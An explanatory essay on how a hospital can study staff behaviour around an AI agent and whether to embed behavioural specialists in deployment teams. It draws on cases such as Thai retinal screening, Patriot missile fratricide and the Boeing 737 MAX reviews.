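The hospital can test a helpful practice by finding out what happens without it. It could compare shifts with and without the experienced nurses, or run a simulation in which staff may not step in when the system fails. If results are much worse without the practice, it is a safety control, and the hospital should give it staff, time and a written description. If results are the same, nurses may be doing exhausting work that doesn't help.

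### How monitoring can push practices out of sight

A hospital that has discovered workarounds may want to watch its staff more closely. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 American businesses that use Claude. At one, a supervisor started each day with an AI report on the output and error rate of all 12 members of a team that extracts data from documents. Heil (2026) recounts in *Can My Boss See This?* that if someone had slowed down during a particular hour, the supervisor could ask what had happened. One executive worried about a "panopticon effect", named after a prison design in which inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching.

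This kind of monitoring can encourage workarounds, because an employee who stops to check a doubtful document also has a slow hour. Another company hoped an AI document-approval tool would double its reviewers' output. Some finished a review in two minutes and others took more than ten, so managers considered gift cards as an incentive to speed up, according to the Chinese business news site Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026). The fast reviewers may be more skilled or may have stopped reading, and managers can't tell which from the times alone.

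Other interviewees hid how they used AI. A legal assistant wrote better letters with AI than his colleagues did, and wouldn't share his method. An executive found that employees wouldn't disclose the ten hours a week AI saved them because they wanted to spend that time walking their dogs. Employees had reason to be careful, because of the AI uses where interviewees said who benefited, 55% increased the company's output and only 1% gave employees more rest. Two-thirds of the companies had reduced hiring because of AI.

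These employees hid their methods to keep an advantage, to rest or to avoid extra work, so the interviews don't establish that monitoring causes secrecy. Heil, who teaches workshops on Microsoft's AI assistant, suggests that people who can't tell whether anyone is watching may keep the messy parts of their work off the record, but he infers this from the questions participants ask him. The companies were also Anthropic customers, not a random sample. Anthropic has an interest in the subject too, since it had just launched a tool that lets employers monitor staff's chats with Claude, as reported in *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats* (Wilkins, 2026). The interviews do show that staff conceal useful habits when they would lose something by being open, and they have more to lose if a manager can use a log against them.

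Suppose the hospital detects 300 visits a month from its computers to private chatbots. After it announces that it will monitor these visits, the number falls to 60, and managers report an 80% reduction. But if nurses have moved 180 visits to their own phones, the true total is 240, a reduction of only 20%, and the hospital can't detect three-quarters of those visits. One way to check is to look at use of the approved assistant, which should have risen by roughly the 240 missing visits if nurses had switched to it.

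The hospital can't give up monitoring, because comparing actions with approvals is a form of monitoring. But it can monitor the agent's changes without ranking the nurses, replace names with codes, and keep the key to those codes from line managers. Anthropic's usage policy requires employers to tell staff about monitoring. Heil argues that people should also know what the records are for, see their own and be able to challenge them.

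### Protecting the people who talk

Before the first interview, managers and staff representatives should sign an agreement on what the specialist will report. Managers learn about practices, causes and risks, but not who described them, and they may not use the interviews for discipline or performance reviews. The agreement must also say that the specialist can't keep silent about immediate danger to a patient, deliberate harm or anything the law requires them to report. Each nurse needs to know this before their interview.

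Removing names doesn't make a report anonymous. If it mentions "a night nurse on the surgical ward who uses a colleague's account", a manager can identify the nurse from the log in minutes. The specialist should combine findings from several wards and leave out identifying details, and managers should promise not to use the logs to identify informants. The specialist should also keep interview notes out of the hospital's AI assistant if managers can read its chats.

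Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which removes identifying details before it shares the reports. The aviation regulator waives penalties for many of the violations that pilots report this way, but only if they were unintentional. A hospital that copied this condition would fail to protect its most important informants, the staff who use workarounds, because workarounds are deliberate by definition.

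Protecting staff from discipline may not be enough to get them to disclose workarounds. One of Anthropic's interviewees compared helping with an automation project to building their own coffin. A nurse who reveals a faster method may fear that the hospital will then give each nurse more patients. If the hospital can't rule that out, it should say so, because staff would have little reason to speak openly in the next round of interviews if it broke a promise.

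To find out how common a practice is, the specialist can use a method that protects each nurse even from the specialist. The statistician Stanley Warner devised the first version of it, called randomised response, in 1965. In a later form, each nurse secretly rolls a die before answering the question "Have you used a colleague's account this month?" Those who roll a one say yes, those who roll a six say no, and the rest tell the truth. A yes therefore proves nothing about the person who gives it. For the whole group,

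share who say yes = 1/6 + 4/6 × share who have used the account

If 70 of 200 nurses say yes, the share who have used a colleague's account is about (0.35 − 0.167) ÷ 0.667, or 27.5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 37%, wider than with a direct question, because the die adds noise. The method also fails if nurses don't trust it and say no whatever they roll.

Nurses will judge any promise by what happens after the first honest answers. If they reveal the borrowed account and the hospital blocks it a week later without speeding up approvals, their shifts become harder because they talked, even though nobody has formally punished them. The specialist will probably hear much less on the next ward.

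## Whether to place specialists inside the deployment team

The specialist who compares the hospital's records and interviews its nurses could visit, write a report and leave. Or the hospital could employ an embedded specialist, who works day to day in the team that sets up and runs the AI system. An embedded specialist hears about plans while the team can still change them, and is still there when the next update arrives.

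The argument for embedding rests on four premises:

- Staff behaviour largely decides whether an AI system helps or harms.
- Engineers miss part of that behaviour.
- Behavioural specialists see what engineers miss.
- Only someone inside the team sees it early enough to change the design.

The argument depends on all four points. If engineers noticed the problems themselves, the hospital could save the specialist's salary, and if a visiting consultant noticed them just as early, it could hire one for a few weeks instead. The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019) made a similar case for AI in intelligence work, calling for behavioural research to guide engineers from design to implementation. That was a research agenda, however, and the better evidence comes from places where specialists have tried working this way.

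### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness unless the damage is caught early. Thailand aims to screen 60% of its roughly 4.5 million diabetic patients each year, but has only about 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the images away, and results can take ten weeks. An AI system from Google Health detected signs of retinal damage with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result within ten minutes, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*.

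Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used a system to screen patients' photographs for disease. The system was trained on high-quality scans and rejected any image below a quality threshold. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and more than a fifth of their images were rejected. Those patients were referred to a specialist on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing the photographs. The system also needed an internet connection, and one nurse complained of screening only ten patients in two hours.

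The threshold could have overwhelmed the specialists, even though it may have seemed cautious to an engineer. Thailand's target means screening 2.7 million people a year. If the system rejected the images of a fifth of them, 540,000 people would need an appointment, or 2,700 for each specialist, not counting the patients who do have the disease.

Nobody could have learned this from accuracy figures. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a trial with 7,651 Thai patients in which the system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. It also reports that 31.5% of patients were referred, but that figure combines referrals for disease, poor eyesight and unreadable images.

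The field researchers worked for Google and could act on what they saw. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes regular visits over eight months, during which the team changed the study's rules. Eye specialists began to review unreadable images alongside the patient's records, so only patients who needed an appointment had to travel.

This is good evidence that engineers can miss something important and that observers can find it, but weaker evidence that the observer has to be a behavioural specialist. The nurses knew about the rejected images from their first busy morning, and an engineer who spent that morning with them would have known too. The researchers also arrived after Google had built the model. They changed how rejected images were handled, but adjusting the model itself was still only a possibility.

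The nurses' behaviour was not the main problem either. They took hurried photographs because patients were waiting, and the other problems came from the light, the internet connection and the threshold. A more accurate version of the premise about behaviour is that outcomes depend on how well the system fits the people and the place. A specialist who looked only at the nurses' attitudes to AI would have missed most of what went wrong.

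### A correct warning that changed nothing

Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes more than 35 years of working with the system as a US Army psychologist.

The Army used the Patriot's automatic mode against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War and came away confident in it. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper on what research had established about people and automation, and warned the system's developers and trainers to be careful with the automatic mode. His warning had no effect, and his project ended that year. He moved to other work, while the Army reduced the training and experience of its Patriot crews.

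In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three airmen. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before each shot, so crews left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby. This safeguard failed when radar interference made the system report a missile that didn't exist. The officer in charge ordered the crews to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and its missile hit the F-18 while searching for the non-existent target.

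An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to stop the engagement. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The improvised safeguard worked only if an officer under pressure remembered which mode the launchers were in. A rehearsal with one crew, the kind of test an embedded specialist would arrange, might have exposed the problem.

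A member of the Army's investigating team later read the 1992 paper and told Hawley that it had predicted everything. The case strongly supports the premise that specialists can see what others miss, but people remember this warning because it came true. A fair test would also count warnings that were not followed by an accident. Hawley says his field is very good at predicting the kinds of error people will make but very weak at predicting when and how often.

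The case also exposes a gap in the argument for embedding, because seeing a problem early is useful only if the specialist can make someone respond. Hawley worked for the same Army and saw the danger 11 years in advance, but nobody had to act on his warning or explain why they hadn't.

### How early is early enough

Hawley admits that human-factors specialists give better advice once a prototype exists than while a system is still on paper. But the American military leaves most of its serious testing until development is nearly complete, when there is rarely time or money for a redesign. Specialists are therefore most useful between the first prototype and the point at which changes become too expensive. A member of the team will know when that period begins, whereas a consultant's contract may not cover it.

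Specialists can also prototype an AI system early by having people play its part. Johnson, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Innovation*, tested a planned family wellness assistant called Nova this way. For four weeks, nine families messaged what was presented as the assistant, while researchers wrote its replies. When both parents used the same chat, they typed over each other and jumped between topics. In twenty minutes, one couple went from house hunting to holiday plans to potty training. The team responded by designing software that sorts a conversation by topic, and applied for several patents.

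The researchers present the study as an answer to companies that consider ethnography too slow and expensive. It shows that a small team can find a design problem before engineers have built anything, but not that the finished product worked better. The researchers were also judging their own method, and all the families had household incomes above $125,000.

The hospital could use the same technique before it buys an agent. A researcher in another room would play the agent for a few simulated night shifts, sending nurses the requests it would send. The hospital could then see whether nurses were approving requests without reading them by the third hour. A hospital usually can't change a supplier's model, but it can choose the alert threshold, the number of approvals and who receives the requests.

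### What the Boeing reviews asked for

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, asked experts from NASA and ten aviation authorities to review how it had approved the flight controls.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that Boeing's safety analysis had assumed pilots would immediately adjust the aircraft to relieve the force if the controls became hard to move. The crews on the two flights that crashed did not respond as assumed. The automated control system, MCAS, had also become much more aggressive during development, but the certification work had not identified how this might add to the crew's workload. Information about MCAS had also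 been deliberately removed from the draft pilot manual.

The reviewers noted that the FAA had very few human-factors experts on its certification staff and recommended adding more. Their recommendation supports the premise that engineers can misjudge how people will behave. It doesn't directly support placing specialists inside the deployment team, because the FAA's experts would check Boeing's designs from outside.

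An expert panel that reported to the FAA in 2024 reviewed Boeing's safety culture, drawing on more than 250 interviews and 4,000 pages of company documents. It said human-factors specialists had worked closely with pilots and engineers in the Seattle area on the 757 and 767, which entered service in the early 1980s. The panel called their work on flight decks the gold standard of its time. Their influence then declined as Boeing reorganised, cut staff, spread its experts across more sites and moved its headquarters away. The panel recommended that Boeing make human factors a high-priority discipline again. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

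Boeing's history is consistent with the idea that specialists do more good when they work near the designers. But Boeing is only one company, and much else changed there over those forty years, so we can't tell from its history how much the loss of the specialists contributed to the crashes.

### Embedded ethics, and the missing comparison

Some research projects have placed ethicists and social scientists inside technical teams. In the 2000s, the social scientist Erik Fisher spent about three years in an American nanotechnology laboratory, regularly asking engineers what they were deciding, what alternatives they had and who might be affected. He reported that their experimental choices and safety practices changed. At the Technical University of Munich, the medical ethicist Alena Buyx and colleagues have proposed "embedded ethics" for medical AI, in which an ethicist joins the developers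 from the start. In 2024, Theresa Willem and colleagues described the methods they had used in such projects, including running workshops, interviewing affected people and observing developers at work.

These projects show that engineers will work with an embedded outsider and sometimes change their plans. The evidence comes largely from the people who did the embedding, who have an interest in its success. Developers may also say that a workshop was thought-provoking without changing the system they build.

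None of the cases here, from the Thai clinics to the ethics projects, compares similar teams with and without an embedded specialist. The argument for embedding therefore rests on plausible mechanisms and individual examples, which are not enough to estimate how many errors a specialist would prevent.

A hospital group introducing the same AI agent at twelve hospitals could run the comparison. It would draw lots to decide which six receive an embedded specialist, and give the other six the same money for an extra nurse or engineer, because otherwise any benefit might come simply from having extra staff. After a year, assessors who don't know which hospitals had specialists would measure how many planted errors staff catch and how many actions bypass the controls. If specialists had no effect, the probability that all six hospitals with one would do better than all six without would be 1 in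 924. A smaller difference would be hard to detect with only twelve hospitals.

### Cost, independence and decoration

The most obvious objection to embedding a specialist is cost. If a specialist's suggestions saved each of 200 nurses five minutes per shift, and each nurse worked 200 shifts a year, the total would be about 3,300 hours, or the working time of two full-time nurses. That would roughly justify one specialist even without any gain in safety. But nurses may not be able to use time saved in five-minute pieces, and the specialist may not find such a saving. For a tool that drafts meeting notes for a dozen people, an embedded specialist would be a waste of money. The cost is easier to justify when mistakes can injure people, many staff use the system, and the hospital can still change it.

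A more serious objection is that insiders lose their independence. After a year of sharing lunches and deadlines with a team, a specialist may be reluctant to tell it that its launch isn't safe. Boeing is a useful parallel because more than 1,000 of its employees carry out approvals and inspections on the FAA's behalf. The 2019 review reported signs of undue pressure on some of them during the 737 MAX programme. Boeing later moved the unit away from the design engineers, but in 2024 the panel still heard from members who feared that raising concerns would harm their careers. Some still reported to their old supervisors despite the formal change. The supervisors who set engineers' pay also took part in annual audits of the engineers' work for the FAA.

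Outsiders have a different weakness. They depend on what insiders tell them. The FAA couldn't independently judge Boeing's plans for certifying MCAS, partly because it knew too little about what MCAS did. The 2019 review recommended a safety function independent of the designers but with the authority to influence the design. For the hospital, this suggests seating the specialist with the project team but having someone outside the team decide the specialist's pay and promotion.

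The hospital might also hire a specialist mainly for appearances. Hawley describes how the American military required "positive human control" of automated weapons without defining it, so a person sitting at the controls was enough to satisfy the rule. Similarly, an embedded specialist can appear on the organisation chart and attend meetings but be left out when the team makes decisions. Counting workshops or interviews won't reveal this. A better safeguard is a written list of the specialist's recommendations, each with a reply from the person responsible, a reason and a date, so that the team can reject recommendations but can't ignore them unnoticed.

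### "Everybody knew that"

Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who studied developers of medical software, found that they often considered her work mere common sense. Her essay on the problem, published in 1999 after her death, lists several misconceptions behind this attitude, including that anybody can do ethnography and that you can find out what people do by asking them.

Findings about behaviour tend to sound obvious once stated. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld demonstrated this in a 1949 review of surveys of American soldiers. He listed six results, such as that men from the countryside had been in better spirits than men from cities, and explained why each might seem too obvious to need a survey. He then revealed that the surveys had found the opposite in every case.

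The hospital can use the same method on its own team. Before the specialist presents results, each engineer and manager writes down a prediction, such as the share of alerts that nurses confirm without visiting the patient. If most predict 10% and the actual figure is 60%, they can't claim they already knew. If most are right, the objection has some merit, and the hospital should spend the specialist's time on questions its staff can't already answer.

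### The Human Terrain System

Conflicts of loyalty are harder to resolve, as the US Army's experience with embedded social scientists showed. Between 2007 and 2014, the Army's Human Terrain System placed civilians, including anthropologists, mainly with combat brigades in Iraq and Afghanistan (Sims, 2015, *The Human Terrain System*). The civilians' job was to help commanders understand the local population, which supporters hoped would reduce casualties on all sides.

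Anthropologists have a duty not to harm the people they study. A villager who explains which families are feuding may help a commander keep the peace, but the same information could help soldiers choose whom to arrest or attack. The researcher can't control how the commander uses it. A villager may also find it hard to refuse an interview when the interviewer arrives with armed soldiers.

In 2009, a commission of the American Anthropological Association concluded that the programme's two goals, research and counterinsurgency, conflicted. Collecting data under those conditions "can no longer be considered a legitimate professional exercise of anthropology", as quoted in ArtsJournal's *Panel*. The commission recommended that the association warn job seekers that the programme was incompatible with the discipline's ethics, according to the website of the documentary *Human Terrain*.

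The programme also had defenders. An account of one team's work, published on E-International Relations, objected that most of the debate relied on people with no direct experience of the programme. Price (2017), in *Human Terrain at the Crossroads*, presented it as a response to clear needs that military leaders had expressed. ASIS International's *Anthropology and the Army* (2010) noted that its benefits were harder to calculate than its cost. CounterPunch's *The Rise and Fall of the Human Terrain System* (2015), a hostile account, put the final cost at more than $725 million.

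Nurses risk their jobs rather than their lives, and they can refuse an interview more easily. But in their case too, the organisation that pays the researcher has power over the people who talk. The most important question is whether the employer needs information about individuals. A brigade fighting insurgents often does, but a hospital that wants to repair its approval process only needs to know that nurses borrow an account and why. It doesn't need their names, so it can promise confidentiality. If the hospital's real aim is to find staff to dismiss, no contract will remove the conflict, and the specialist should turn down the job.

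### Four alternatives

Outside reviewers are the most independent and can compare the hospital with others. They are well suited to checking a system before launch or after an accident. But they see the ward for only a few days, when staff are behaving more carefully than usual, and they rely on the hospital to tell them what has changed.

A central team shares its specialists among many projects. Meshkati, an engineering professor who had served on the 2024 panel, told the US Senate that human factors should be a stand-alone discipline at companies such as Boeing (*Oral Statement of Dr. Najmedin (Najm) Meshkati*, 2024). A separate discipline gives specialists colleagues who can check their work and a manager who doesn't depend on the launch. The 2024 panel also heard from approval staff at Boeing's outlying sites who felt isolated and poorly supported, and a lone specialist in a project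 team could easily feel the same. But four specialists shared among twenty projects can give each project only one day a week, and the night shift may never see them.

Engineers trained in human factors would use that training in decisions that no specialist hears about, such as the wording of an error message. Meshkati wants companies that build safety-critical systems to be run by engineers thoroughly trained in human factors. A trained engineer would probably have asked how Thai nurses took their photographs. But an engineer with a deadline has little time to observe night shifts, and nurses may hesitate to criticise a system in front of the person who built it. Training works better as a supplement to specialists, because it also teaches engineers when to ask for help.

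In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (July 2026), Wood proposed a different role. Wood suggests that in medicine and war, where AI mistakes can quickly kill, people should begin by treating autonomous systems somewhat like working dogs. The person in charge would be a "handler" rather than a user, and would be clearly responsible for what the system does. A handler would need more than a list of dos and don'ts, because the system adapts to its surroundings and nobody can fully predict it.

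Wood also separates trust in a system's performance, meaning its capability and reliability, from moral trust. A commander could reasonably trust a weapon to hit vehicles reliably but not to take account of the civilians beside them. Similarly, a hospital handler might trust an agent to find an empty intensive care bed but not to decide who should have it.

A handler could stop an agent on Saturday night, which a specialist who studies the ward on Tuesday can't do. But handlers would be expensive, because covering every hour of the year takes about five full-time staff (8,760 hours at roughly 1,700 hours each). Hawley's experience suggests that training them would be demanding too. He recommends long practice on difficult cases and reports that the Army moves Patriot operators to other jobs before they become truly proficient. The comparison with dogs also fails when a supplier updates the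 agent, because a dog doesn't acquire new habits overnight. Handlers would still leave some of the specialist's work undone, since a handler who is watching the agent isn't studying how forty other nurses work around it.

| Arrangement | What it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded specialist | Finds problems while the team can still change its plans | Loyalty to the team |
| Outside reviewers | Give an independent judgment at important points | Short visits and second-hand information |
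| Central team | Compares projects and protects specialists' careers | Little time on each ward |
| Trained engineers | Improve many small design decisions | Little time to observe, and staff may not be frank with them |
| Trained handlers | Supervise the system during every shift | Costly, and they don't study their colleagues |

The hospital can combine these options. Probably the most promising combination is to have a specialist who belongs to a central team but works within the project in the months around a launch, and an outside reviewer who checks the result. A hospital that can afford only one measure for a low-risk tool should train its engineers.

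### Who AI companies employ

A hospital might hope that its supplier already employs such people. AI companies do hire specialists in behaviour, but for several different jobs.

Philosophers work on what a model should value and how it should act when those values conflict. Amanda Askell has led the work on the character of Anthropic's Claude models, and Iason Gabriel has worked on the ethics of AI assistants at Google DeepMind. Philosophers can help decide how an agent should treat a patient's wishes, but it isn't their job to study how staff work on night shifts.

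Model behaviour researchers test and adjust how a model behaves, such as how readily it flatters users. In September 2025, OpenAI moved its team of about 14 people doing this work into the larger group responsible for the later stages of training. This was also a form of embedding, but it placed specialists in machine behaviour among the people who train the model.

User researchers study the people who use a system. Emma Beede was a user experience researcher at Google when she visited the Thai clinics, and Anthropic has interviewed staff at businesses that use Claude. Of the three groups, user researchers are the closest to what the hospital needs, but they normally work on the supplier's product rather than on one hospital's wards.

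*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, a 2019 paper by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, was a public appeal for such specialists. They argued that if companies train AI on human judgments, safety depends on how well people judge. They proposed experiments in which people would stand in for AI systems in debates, because the systems weren't yet good enough. They were concerned with how to train models, whereas the hospital has to work with one that is already trained.

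More recent hiring has favoured sales. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, counted open positions in March 2026. Sales and related roles made up 31% of those at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, compared with 12% and 7% for research. Within a year, the share of technical roles that help customers adopt AI had grown from 5% to 11% at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. The count excludes existing staff and doesn't separate philosophers from researchers on models or users. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, gave a rough estimate of existing staff, suggesting that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

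The engineers who help customers adopt AI will be the supplier's most visible people at the hospital. They may notice that nurses struggle with a screen and fix it. But their employer benefits when nurses use the agent more, so the hospital shouldn't rely on the engineers to find out whether nurses use it too much.

### Setting up the role

The specialist should start before the hospital chooses a supplier, while it can still ask for a different screen or fewer approvals. Two months is enough to observe the wards without the new system and record how often nurses already miss sepsis. Without that record, nobody can later tell which problems the system caused. The specialist should stay for at least six months after launch, because habits such as confirming from the desk take time to form.

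The specialist needs access to the wards at all hours, to the system's logs and to the supplier's test results, and should get advance notice of updates. The specialist also needs a place in the meetings that set thresholds and launch dates, and a small budget for simulations. Access to nurses' personnel files would do more harm than good, since nurses would have reason to wonder why the specialist wanted the files.

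The specialist should report to the head of patient safety, who should also decide the specialist's pay and appraisal. The project manager can assign daily tasks but shouldn't control the specialist's career. Given how Boeing's new reporting lines worked in practice, the head of patient safety should meet the specialist every two weeks and ask what the project team would prefer not to hear. The hospital should also review what its bonuses reward. The 2024 panel calculated that product safety determined only about 4% of Boeing executives' annual bonus for 2022. If the hospital's project manager earns a bonus for launching on time, a specialist who recommends a delay will be putting that bonus at risk.

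Hawley's unanswered warning is the best argument for giving the specialist some power over the launch. The specialist could be allowed to delay it once, for up to ten working days, by naming a specific danger and a test that would show whether it is real. Only the medical director could overrule the delay, by giving written reasons. An unlimited veto would go too far, because delay can also harm patients. If the system would save twelve lives a year, a two-week delay would mean about 0.5 more deaths on average. The team can avoid many disputes by agreeing in advance on results that would postpone the launch, such as nurses catching fewer than half of the planted errors in a simulation.

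The confidentiality agreement with staff should cover the whole time the specialist is embedded, not just formal interviews, because nurses will say things over coffee that they would never say in a recorded interview. The specialist's contract should specify what happens to the field notes when the specialist leaves, and allow the specialist to report serious dangers to the regulator. No contract can guarantee that a court won't demand the notes, so the specialist should avoid writing down names.

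After six months, the hospital should look for changes it can trace to the specialist's work, such as an approval step the team removed or a threshold it adjusted. The team should have replied to every recommendation, and nurses should have started bringing problems to the specialist without being asked. A rise in reported workarounds during these months may be a good sign, because staff may be talking more openly rather than breaking more rules.

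The hospital should also repeat its reliance test with new records. Before any changes, its nurses resisted 24 of the 80 wrong answers where their own first judgment had been right. If they now resist 36 of 80, that is an improvement of 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 30, so the hospital should test more records before concluding that the nurses have improved. It must also check that they still accept the system's useful corrections, and compare actions with approvals again to see whether fewer actions bypass the controls.

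If nothing has improved, the list of recommendations will help explain why. The specialist needs more authority if the team ignored sound advice. If the team followed the advice and the results stayed the same, the hospital should change the specialist's approach or spend the money on more nurses.
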